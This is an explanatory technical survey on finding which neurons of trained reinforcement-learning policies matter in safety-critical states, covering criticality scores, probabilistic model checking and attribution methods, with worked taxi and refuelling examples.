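# Which neurons matter in safety-critical states? Interpreting trained reinforcement learning policies

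## Trained policies, their neurons and the safety question

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number that rates the result, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that bring a higher total. In one small test environment, a simulated taxi on a grid must collect passengers and take them to their destinations without running out of fuel. After training, a neural network picks every move. A poor move on a full tank usually just makes the route longer, but the same move can leave the taxi stranded when the fuel is nearly gone.

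Which parts of the network matter when fuel is low, and do the same parts matter when the tank is full? Researchers call a state critical if it meets a stated rule for when the choice of action matters greatly, and ordinary if it doesn't. The rule differs from study to study. Only a few small studies have compared the two kinds of state directly, but a larger body of work on trained networks is indirectly relevant.

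### The taxi as a decision problem

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software for checking trained agents, describes the taxi in full. A state is a list of numbers, called features, that give the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and destination, the remaining fuel, whether the passenger is on board, and how many jobs the taxi has finished. The six actions are north, east, south, west, pick up and drop. The tank holds ten units of fuel, and the task ends after two jobs. The reward is in practice a penalty of 0 for a successful drop, 21 for a pick-up, and otherwise 21 plus the grid distance to wherever the taxi has to go next.

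Such a problem is formally called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking a given action in a given state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so how the taxi reached a corner with three units of fuel doesn't affect what can happen next.

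A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which give one action per state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of present and future rewards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return if the agent takes action a in state s. This estimate can be wrong in states that training seldom visited.

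### The policy network

The policy network takes in the features of a state and gives each action a score or a probability. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation for that state. With the common ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, the activation equals the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

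A hypothetical neuron in a taxi policy receives two numbers from earlier layers, the distance still to drive and the fuel left, with weights +1 and −1. Its activation is max(0, distance − fuel). At distance 5 and fuel 3, the activation is 2; at distance 5 and fuel 8, the sum is −3, so the activation is 0. Such a neuron would be convenient to find, but training does not guarantee that one exists. The same information could just as well be spread over a hundred neurons, none of which has a meaning that can be stated in a phrase.

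The number of neurons and weights makes the search hard. The taxi networks of Gross and colleagues have four layers of 512 neurons, or 2,048 in all, and there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights between two neighbouring layers of that width. Some policy networks also use tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. In those networks "inactive" has no natural meaning, because the activation is almost never exactly zero.

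### Two ways to train a policy

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced deep Q-learning in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their network has one output per action, so a single pass gives the Q-values of all actions in a state. Training rests on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

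Here s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the taxi drives north at a penalty of 25, and the best Q-value in the new state is −200. With γ = 0.99, the target for "north" is −25 − 198 = −223. If the network's output was −210, a training step adjusts the weights to lower it. The agent stores its past transitions in a memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive transitions are too similar to be good training data. It also takes a random action some of the time, to explore options it would otherwise never try. After training, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. Only the order of the outputs affects this choice, so adding 50 to all six would not change any decision.

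Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternate between running the current policy to collect experience and improving it on that experience. For each action the agent took, the method estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. Training then raises the probability of actions with positive A and lowers that of the others, within limits. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

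min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a good action that had probability 0.50 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.60. The limit is not a refinement. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with it and −0.39 without it.

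Deep Q-networks and PPO differ in what their outputs mean. A deep Q-network estimates the reward for each action, so a wide gap between the best and worst action suggests that the choice matters a lot. PPO's action probabilities don't show how much the choice matters. A policy may give "north" a probability of 0.99 because every other move is disastrous, or because north is very slightly better and training ran long enough to settle on it.

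### Stating and checking a safety property

The taxi's reward does not include fuel. A policy may still learn to save it, since a stranded taxi delivers nobody, but the reward does not require this. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) describe a similar taxi policy, which is rewarded for delivering passengers and so might ignore collisions. A penalty for an empty tank would only partly help, because training maximises the average total reward, and a policy can still earn more on average by accepting a small chance of running out of fuel in exchange for shorter trips.

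A safety property is a precise statement about what may happen, separate from the reward. Researchers in this area usually write it in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which goes back to Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*. For the taxi:

P<0.01 (◇ empty)

The diamond means "at some point", and "empty" labels every state with no fuel left. The whole formula means the taxi has a less than 1% chance of ever running out of fuel.

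Test drives can only estimate that probability. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, a tester who watches 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the general point that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. It also separates checks on a single decision from checks on whole sequences of events. Running out of fuel requires the second kind of check, because no single move empties a full tank.

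Model checking computes the probability from a formal model of the environment. A later paper by Gross (2026), also titled *COOL-MC*, contains a model small enough to work through by hand. From state 0, action a0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to the goal with probability 0.3. Action a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to "empty" with probability 0.6. State 1 has only one action, which leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to "empty" with probability 0.2. The risk of ending up empty has a single value only once a policy fixes the action in state 0. If the policy picks a0, the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and if it picks a1, the risk is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Fixing the policy leaves a set of states connected only by probabilities, which is called the induced Markov chain.

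For a real policy network, software builds the chain step by step. It starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats this from each of those states. The chain leaves out states that the policy never reaches. The taxi model has 8,576 states, while the chain that Gross and colleagues built for one trained policy has 252. They passed it to Storm, the model checker that Hensel, Junges and colleagues describe in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020). A model checker takes a model and a property and reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that memory or time ran out. It can also compute the probability of an event. For this policy, the probability of ever running out of fuel was 0 and the probability of finishing two jobs was 1.

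These numbers are exact only for the model. If a real taxi burned more fuel uphill, the zero would not apply to that taxi. Scale is the other limit. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the same software failed on a 12 × 12 grid with two moving obstacles, where the chain had grown to almost three million states.

### Reasons to look inside

A model checker can establish that a policy is safe in the model without showing how it picks its actions, and a policy can pass for reasons its owner would not like. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a PPO policy to choose fluid and drug doses in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. Patients in the model survived with probability 0.8751, the maximum for any policy (the minimum is 0.633). Gross then shuffled the values of one input feature at a time and counted how often the chosen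 action changed. In 93.4% of states, the most important feature was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may therefore be continuing or adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the state of the patient's organs. This does not lower survival in the model, which is already at its maximum, but it might for patients whom the model does not represent.

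An audit can also find clear faults. In the bridge-maintenance study that contains the four-state example, Gross trained a PPO policy to maintain three bridges for 20 simulated years. Under this policy, a bridge failed with probability 3.55%, while the best possible policy has a failure probability of zero. When Gross changed the year input so that the network always received one of the plan's last four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The likely reason is that a collapse after year 20 carries no penalty, so the agent gains by saving on repairs near the end. The deterioration rates are partly invented and there was only one training run, so the percentages are weak evidence about anything outside this model, but the fault is real, and the total reward would not have revealed it.

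Both audits changed the network's inputs and observed its outputs, but neither identified the neurons through which the year or the last dose affects the output.

Compression is a more practical motive. Developers shrink networks by pruning, which sets weights to zero, and a connection that looks idle in ordinary driving may be essential when only one unit of fuel is left. Gross and Spieker therefore prune the network, rebuild the induced Markov chain and recheck the property. If the probability has not changed, the pruned connections did not matter for that property, though they may matter for another.

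### Four questions about neurons

A neuron can "matter" in a dangerous state in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Someone who says a neuron matters in a safety-critical state may mean that it is active there. Anyone with access to the network can check this by running the network on that state and recording the activations. The invented neuron max(0, distance − fuel) would be active in low-fuel states. But its activation could still have no effect on the chosen action, because its outgoing weights might be close to zero or might raise all six Q-values by the same amount without changing their order.

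They may mean that it is active together with other neurons. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation. Let a and b be the activations of two neurons in each of a set of states, with means ā and b̄. Then

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

where the sums run over the states. The result lies between −1 and 1. A neuron with activations 0, 0, 2, 4 in four states and one with 1, 1, 2, 3 have r = 1, since the two rise in strict proportion even though the values differ. Correlation belongs to a set of states and never to a single one, and in a small set high values turn up by chance. A ReLU neuron that stays at zero throughout has no defined correlation with anything. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, link all the neurons of a taxi policy by such correlations and look for the best-connected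 ones. Two neurons can correlate strongly because both follow the fuel level, with neither affecting the other or the action. The same study accordingly adds a separate test, in which the connections of highly ranked input neurons are cut and the safety property is checked again.

To test whether a neuron affects a policy's choice of action, researchers alter the neuron and check whether the action changes. They can ablate it, which replaces its activation with a fixed value such as zero, or prune it. Attribution methods need less computation. They estimate what an experiment might find by calculating how much a neuron contributed to an output. Some researchers change the training itself, hoping to produce groups of neurons that do separate jobs and can be switched off one group at a time. If removing a neuron changes nothing, the policy may still use the information it carries, because another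 neuron may carry the same signal. For example, if two neurons both track a taxi's fuel, removing either may have no effect, while removing both strands the taxi. A changed action also doesn't necessarily change the risk, since two routes to the same passenger may be equally long.

The most demanding meaning concerns what the neuron computes. Case studies of single policies investigate this, usually by combining recordings with interventions. Suppose a neuron is active when fuel is low, and setting it to zero makes the taxi pick a worse move. The neuron might compute max(0, distance − fuel), or it might compute max(0, 4 − fuel), which doesn't depend on distance. At distance 4 the two formulas give identical activations at every fuel level, so data from such states can't distinguish them. At fuel 3 and distance 1, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1, so a recording from that state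 would show which of the two fits.

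## How a state comes to be called safety-critical

To find out whether different neurons matter in critical states, researchers must first sort the policy's states into critical and ordinary ones. The answer depends on the rule they use. Under one rule, a taxi beside its passenger is in a critical state because a wrong move reduces its reward. Under another, a state is critical only if some moves carry a high risk of running out of fuel and others don't. The two rules select different states, so a neuron that is active in one rule's critical states may be inactive in the other's.

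Many of the rules for calling a state safety-critical come from outside safety research. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting in which an experienced agent can give a learner only a limited amount of advice, and gives it in states whose importance exceeds a threshold. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects an agent's most important moments for a short summary of its behaviour.

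### Gaps and variances in Q-values

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state s by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions a. To turn the score into a label, researchers choose a threshold and count every state at or above it as critical. Gross and Spieker did this for a taxi policy with a threshold of 100. A variant in *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing agents, subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, so the score is large only if one action stands out from all the others.

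The variance of the Q-values takes every action into account. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, suggested a criticality proportional to the variance of the optimal policy's Q-values over the actions. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the Q-values of the current policy π and give every action equal weight:

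SI(s) = Var[Q^π(s, a)]

They derive this from the uncertainty about the return. The total variance of the return is the variance of the Q-values across actions plus the average variance within each action. Fixing the action removes the first term.

Karino and colleagues tested the score on a maze of 121 cells, divided by a column of cliffs with a single opening. The agent earns 1 at the goal and loses 1 at a cliff. The score was highest in the opening, where two of the four moves lead to a cliff. Without discounting, the Q-values there would be −1, −1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 1. A cell with a cliff on one side would have Q-values of −1, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.75. The gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is 2 in both cells, so the gap rule would rate them equally.

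Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. A state is critical under their value-based rule if

max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions and t is the threshold. The left side is the expected cost of taking one action at random instead of the best one. Huang and colleagues wanted to show people a policy's critical states so that they could judge when to trust it. In a driving simulator, they ran each policy for 10,000 time steps, kept the 10% of states with the highest scores, grouped these into ten clusters and showed the top state of each.

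Three invented states with 21 actions each show how much the formulas' results can differ. The first two come from *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to argue against using variance.

| Q-values of the 21 actions | Highest − lowest | Highest − second | Highest − average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 100, twenty at −100 | 200 | 200 | 190.5 | 1,814 |
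| Evenly spaced from −100 to 100 | 200 | 10 | 100 | 3,667 |
| Twenty at 100, one at −100 | 200 | 0 | 9.5 | 1,814 |

The gap between the highest and lowest values is the same in every case. Variance is largest for the evenly spaced values, although a random action does far more harm when only one action is good. Variance is also the same for a state with only one good action as for a state with only one bad action.

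The state with a single bad action resembles an example in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022), in which a car drives along an empty straight road. A sharp turn would put it into a wall, but small changes of speed or direction do no harm. The variance may be low because most actions are harmless, even though one action could cause a serious crash. Whether the state should count as critical depends on whether "critical" means that one action could cause a crash or that the driver has to choose carefully.

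Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the policy takes it. With the values in the table's last row, a policy that turns into the wall one time in ten has a weighted variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 200² = 3,600, while one that does so one time in a thousand has a weighted variance of about 40. The same stretch of road therefore becomes less critical as the policy improves, which may match how people use the word "critical". But the weighting makes the rule useless for a deterministic policy, whose weighted variance is zero in every state.

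### Entropy, read in both directions

Huang and colleagues also give a rule that needs only the action probabilities. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With six actions, the entropy is zero if one is certain and about 1.79 if all are equally likely. A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold, meaning the policy gives most of the probability to a few actions.

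Low entropy marks a state as critical only if training encourages the policy to act randomly where its choice has little effect. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness as well as return. A policy trained for return alone may be almost deterministic everywhere, which would make every state look critical. Even with soft actor-critic, they found the Q-value rule more reliable. A policy can raise its entropy through quirks of the environment, for instance by spreading its choices over out-of-range actions that the simulator clips to the same limit.

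Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, treat high entropy as the sign of a critical state. Their agent is a language model that answers questions by searching the web. In each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they repeatedly drew an action from the agent's distribution, let the agent finish without further randomness, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. The choice of action had almost no effect on the reward in more than half of the states, while the standard deviation exceeded 0.4 in about 10%. High-criticality states had clearly higher entropy (p = 0.002).

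Part of that result follows from the measure itself. A confident agent takes nearly the same action every time, and identical actions can't produce much variation in reward. A state in which the agent confidently takes the one action that avoids a disaster would therefore score close to zero, though Huang and colleagues would call it critical. The sign of the formula is also easy to get wrong. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes its importance score as negative entropy but gives the formula for entropy, which ranks states in the opposite order.

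### True criticality and its proxies

None of these scores comes with a way to find out how often it is wrong. Grushin and colleagues supply one by defining true criticality as the reward an agent is expected to lose if it takes n random actions in a row, starting at time t:

c(t, n; π) = E[R | policy π] − E[R | n random actions, then π]

R is the discounted return from time t onward. The random actions are drawn uniformly from all available actions, including the one the policy would have taken. If n = 1, the Q-values are exact, and the policy takes the highest-valued action, then true criticality equals the best-minus-average score of Huang and colleagues. Larger values of n cover situations in which one random action is harmless but ten are not.

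Grushin and colleagues estimate it by saving the state of a simulated game and replaying the game from that point with random actions. They do this at least ten times and until the estimated sampling error is small. They count rewards over 459 steps, by which time a discount factor of 0.99 has shrunk a reward to 1% of its value. Collecting data for two Atari games and two training methods took about a week on one computer, so the method is far too slow to use while an agent is running.

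A proxy is a score that takes little compute and tends to rise with true criticality. For agents trained with APE-X, a form of deep Q-learning, the proxy was the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. For agents trained with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, it was the gap between the largest and smallest log-probabilities. Grushin and colleagues compared proxy and true criticality at 1,000 moments for each agent, with n from 1 to 32. They chose half of these moments to cover the whole range of proxy values, because high values are rare in normal play.

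The relationship between the proxy and true criticality was noisy. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a shooting game, one random action usually did little harm unless the proxy was above 5, while 16 random actions did noticeable harm even at a proxy of 1. Many moments with very high proxy values had a true criticality near zero for up to four random actions. In Pong, the A3C agent won by 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21, but its proxy underestimated true criticality at values from roughly 4 to 8, so an agent can play almost perfectly and still give a poor indication of which moments matter.

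Grushin and colleagues convert the proxy into a safety margin, the largest number of random actions for which the expected loss stays within a chosen tolerance. They use the 95th percentile of true criticality at each proxy value, so the margin should hold about 95% of the time. On 200 moments held back for testing, the percentile bounds held in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, agent and n.

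Grushin and colleagues then looked at what happened just before the agent lost in 100 games of Beamrider. With a tolerance of 1 unit of reward, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over a game and 2.5 one step before it died. For APE-X, the averages were 4.7 and 2.0. The proxy was in the top 5% of its values just before 47% of the A3C agent's deaths and 22% of the APE-X agent's, well above the 5% expected by chance. They infer that supervising 5% of decisions might prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses, but this is optimistic because the proxy was measured one step before death, when a supervisor may have no good action left.

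True criticality is also misleadingly low when the policy is about to make a fatal mistake. Random actions are then no worse than the policy's own choice, so the expected loss is close to zero or even negative. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect the proxy to remain high in such cases because the network has learned from similar situations in which the choice mattered. The low margins before death support this expectation. Comparing random actions with those of an optimal policy would avoid the problem, but finding an optimal policy may be infeasible.

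Random actions are a crude model of error, because a robot arm is more likely to miss by a few millimetres than to swing in an arbitrary direction. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) define criticality as the largest increase in expected failure that a small, bounded change to the action can cause. They freeze a policy that has learned from demonstrations and train a second network to disturb the policy's actions just enough to make it fail. In one hammering demonstration, their score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything. The variance of Q-values and the best-minus-average score missed this phase and peaked during contact.

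Ciftci and colleagues also tested their score by retraining policies with extra weight on high-scoring states. The average success rate over four simulated tasks was 61.5% with weighting by their score, 49.2% by variance, 46.0% by best-minus-average, and 48.5% with no weighting. Their score gave no gain on peg insertion (25%, against 26% without weighting). The averages suggest that the score identifies states where training for precision improves success, which is related to safety but does not measure it.

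### Labels that come from risk

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave reward out altogether. They start from a model of the environment and a safety property, and compute the risk of each action:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1)

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The term risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation within the next h − 1 steps that any policy could achieve from s′. The risk of an action thus assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With a threshold ε, every state falls into one of four categories:

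- Safe: every action has a risk of at most ε.
- Critical: at least one action has a risk of at most ε, and at least one has a higher risk.
- Dangerous: every action has a risk above ε, but no violation has happened yet.
- Unsafe: the state already violates the property.

Rieder and colleagues use the categories to build a shield, software that blocks actions that are too risky. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action. In one test environment, a frozen lake with holes, each move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction. They set ε to 0.075 with no time limit. On one tile, moving north has at least a 0.08 probability of ending in a hole, even if every later move is the safest available, so the shield blocks it. For a highway and an aircraft taxiway, they set ε to zero, so the shield blocks any action that could violate the property.

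The same state can be dangerous, critical or safe depending on the risk threshold ε. In the four-state model from Gross's bridge-maintenance study, the two actions in state 0 carry risks of 0.14 and 0.68, so the state is dangerous at ε = 0.1, critical at ε = 0.2 and safe at ε = 0.7. *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines a safety-critical state more broadly, as one with at least one unsafe action, which includes states in which every action is unsafe.

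The four categories depend on the environment, not on the trained policy. A policy can crash soon after leaving a "safe" state because the calculation assumes safer behaviour than the policy may show. Gross and Spieker base one kind of label on the policy itself. Once model checking has verified a property such as "the taxi finishes two jobs with probability 1", they label all the states involved with that property. They can then compare these states with those for another property, such as finishing one job.

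This kind of label describes a whole task, not individual moments of danger, so a taxi with a full tank and one with a single unit of fuel can receive the same label. If the policy finishes two jobs with probability 1 from the start, it must also do so from every state it reaches on the way, since a lower probability in any of them would bring the starting probability below 1. Gross and Spieker then divide such a set of states with the gap rule. In their comparison, critical states are therefore those where a wrong move would be much worse than the right one by the network's estimate, but where this policy, in this model, always goes on to succeed.

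### Large stakes without danger, and danger without large stakes

Suppose the best action in a state has a Q-value of −980 and the worst has −1000. Every action may be disastrous, but the gap is only 20, so the state is not critical under a threshold of 100. A second state, where the best action has a Q-value of 500 and the worst has 350, has a gap of 150 and is critical even if nothing unsafe is nearby. Rieder and colleagues would call the first state dangerous if its large negative values reflect a likely violation whatever the agent does. They would call the second safe if no action there has a risk above ε.

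Both situations occur in practice. The cars in Huang and colleagues' simulator can steer but not brake, and they sometimes reach positions where a crash is inevitable. All actions then have similarly bad values, so the best-minus-average score is low. Karino and colleagues report a harmless case in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. One frame just before a hit was not critical because the paddle was already in place and no action could make it miss. The choice of action can also matter when there is no danger. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a small version of Pac-Man, where the gap rule assigns high importance to positions right next to food.

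These errors arise because the gap measures only the difference between Q-values in a state. Adding 1,000 to every Q-value leaves the gap unchanged, so it doesn't measure how good or bad the situation is overall. A second rule could flag states whose best Q-value is very low, but it would find a danger only if the reward penalizes that danger. The taxi's reward ignores fuel, and an empty tank ends the episode, which stops the other penalties. An action that strands the taxi therefore need not have a low Q-value.

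### Reward scale, estimation errors and thresholds

A fixed threshold is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the exact Q-values and the gaps between them grow tenfold, and the variances of the Q-values grow a hundredfold. A state that had a gap of 20 now has a gap of 200 and crosses a threshold of 100, even though what can happen to the taxi hasn't changed. At the taxi's usual penalty of a little over 21 per move, a threshold of 100 equals the penalty for between four and five moves.

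Errors in the learned Q-values also push states across the threshold, and they tend to inflate the gap. Suppose six actions are equally good and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 40. The true gap is zero, but the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is about 101, and the expected best-minus-average score is about 51. Bad actions make this worse because a trained agent seldom takes them and so has little data on their outcomes, yet the gap rule depends directly on the estimate for the worst action. Grushin and colleagues rejected a definition of true criticality based on the policy's worst-rated action because that action might not actually be bad. Ciftci and colleagues raise the same difficulty for variance and best-minus-average scores, which need accurate values for every action.

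Some researchers avoid the problem of scale by fixing the share of states that count as critical. Karino and colleagues set the threshold so that the top 10% qualify, and in large environments they recalculated it every 1,000 steps from the 1,000 most recently visited states. Multiplying the rewards then doesn't change the labels. However, about 10% of states will count as critical even in an environment with no hazards, and the same state can gain or lose the label when the policy starts to visit different places. Karino and colleagues found that shares between 5% and 50% made no significant difference to how fast their agents learned. In a comparison of neurons, though, raising the share from 5% to 50% would make the critical group ten times as large, and most of it would be states that the stricter threshold counted as ordinary.

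## Calculating a neuron's contribution to an action

Once the states have labels, calculating a neuron's contribution to the action is the least compute-intensive way to compare its role in critical and ordinary states. An attribution method uses the network's weights and its activations in one state to calculate a number for each neuron. The methods rest on different assumptions and can give different numbers for the same neuron in the same state.

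### The margin between two actions

Only the order of the scores decides the action, so the quantity to explain is the margin between two actions a and b:

m(s) = score(s, a) − score(s, b)

The margin is positive when the policy scores a above b. If the network uses the usual softmax function to convert scores to probabilities, the margin is also the logarithm of a's probability divided by b's. With more than two actions, the analyst has to choose b. The action with the second-highest score is a natural choice, but in a dangerous state the most harmful action may be more informative. A neuron can matter for one of these margins and not for the other.

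A hand-built policy makes the methods easy to compare. Its only input is the fuel level f, a whole number from 0 to 10. It has two ReLU neurons and two actions:

n1 = max(0, 3 − f)
n2 = max(0, 2 − f)
refuel score = 10(n1 − n2)
drive score = 5

| Fuel | n1 | n2 | Refuel score | Margin (refuel − drive) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 5 | refuel |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 | refuel |
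| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | refuel |
| 3 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | drive |

The policy refuels exactly when the fuel is at most 2. Suppose we call these states critical. Both neurons are then inactive in all eight ordinary states, and their activations increase together as the fuel runs down. Anyone who looked only at activity would call both of them danger neurons.

### Gradients and relevance scores

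Activation times gradient is the simplest formula that takes the rest of the network into account. For a neuron with activation aᵢ, the contribution is

Cᵢ = aᵢ · ∂m/∂aᵢ

The gradient ∂m/∂aᵢ is the rate at which the margin changes when the activation changes slightly. In the refuelling policy it is 10 for n1 and −10 for n2. With an empty tank, n1 therefore contributes 3 × 10 = 30 and n2 contributes 2 × (−10) = −20. These contributions sum to 10, and subtracting the drive score of 5 gives the margin of 5.

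Multiplying by the gradient corrects two faults of ranking neurons by activation alone. The first is that activation depends on how the weights are scaled. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation without changing any decision. The gradient halves, so the product stays the same. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out the second fault, that a ReLU activation is never negative and so cannot show whether the neuron raises or lowers an output.

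The formula assumes that the slope at the current state holds all the way down to zero. It fails here when applied to the input instead of the neurons. At f = 1, a small change in fuel moves n1 and n2 by the same amount, their effects cancel, and the gradient of the margin with respect to fuel is zero. The formula therefore gives the fuel level a contribution of zero, even though the taxi is about to run out. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) makes the general point that gradient-based methods usually fail to capture conflicts between features. In this policy, the conflict is visible one layer further in, where the neurons' contributions at f = 1 are 20 and −10.

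Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line from a baseline a′ to the actual activations a:

Cᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂aᵢ (a′ + t(a − a′)) dt

The contributions then add up to the actual margin minus the margin at the baseline, a property called completeness. If both baseline activations are zero, the empty-tank contributions are again 30 and −20. They sum to 10, which is the increase from the baseline margin of −5 to the actual margin of 5.

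The inventors of integrated gradients argued that only methods of its family can meet a short list of reasonable requirements, including completeness. These methods add up gradients along a path on which no input reverses direction. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false. The original argument relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises, but a neural network's output can fall as an input rises. Their counterexample is the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). A path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1) meets the listed requirements but assigns contributions of 1 and −1, although the function is zero at both ends. The claim holds if another requirement is added, but the axioms alone don't determine which method to use.

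Dhamdhere and colleagues carry the idea to hidden neurons by moving the network's input, instead of the activations, from a baseline to its actual value. They add up how much of the change in the output passes through each neuron, and call the total the neuron's conductance:

Cond(i) = ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂aᵢ · (daᵢ/dt) dt

For n1 this equals 10 times the difference between its activation at the input and its activation at the baseline. With a full tank as the baseline and an empty tank as the input, the conductances are again 30 and −20. But many people set the baseline input to zero by default, which here means an empty tank. Both neurons then have a conductance of zero at f = 0, the most dangerous state, and at f = 2 their conductances are −20 and 20, so n1 appears to oppose refuelling. Lundstrom and colleagues note the same problem with images, where a black baseline gives black pixels no credit even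 in a picture of a blackbird.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer and bⱼ the constant added at j. In the basic version,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ) · Rⱼ

with a tiny number ε added to the denominator, with matching sign, to avoid division by zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in ReLU networks this version gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. The two neurons get 30 and −20 yet again.

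A common variant keeps only positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ · Rⱼ

where (z)⁺ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Under this rule n1 gets all the relevance and n2 gets none, in every state, because its only outgoing weight is negative. A neuron whose job is to hold an action back would never appear in such a ranking.

The values 30 and −20 repeat because the margin is a linear function of n1 and n2. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, basic LRP and removing single features all agree on a linear model. On any nonlinear model, none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions between features.

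### Removing a neuron and choosing its replacement

Single-neuron ablation skips the gradient and recalculates the margin with the neuron's activation fixed at some constant c:

Cᵢ = m(a) − m(a with aᵢ = c)

With c = 0, the contributions on an empty tank are 30 for n1 and −20 for n2. If n1 is removed, the policy never refuels. Removing n2 raises the refuel score on an empty tank from 10 to 30 and leaves the policy's choice of action unchanged at every fuel level. Removing a neuron reverses a positive margin only if the neuron's contribution is larger than the margin. The margin here is 5, so removing n1 reverses it, while removing n2 widens it because n2's contribution is negative.

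This result for n2 holds only with two actions. Suppose the taxi can also drop off a passenger, which scores 12 at the destination. The intact policy drops off the passenger even when the tank is empty, because refuelling scores only 10. With n2 set to zero, refuelling scores 30, so the policy refuels instead.

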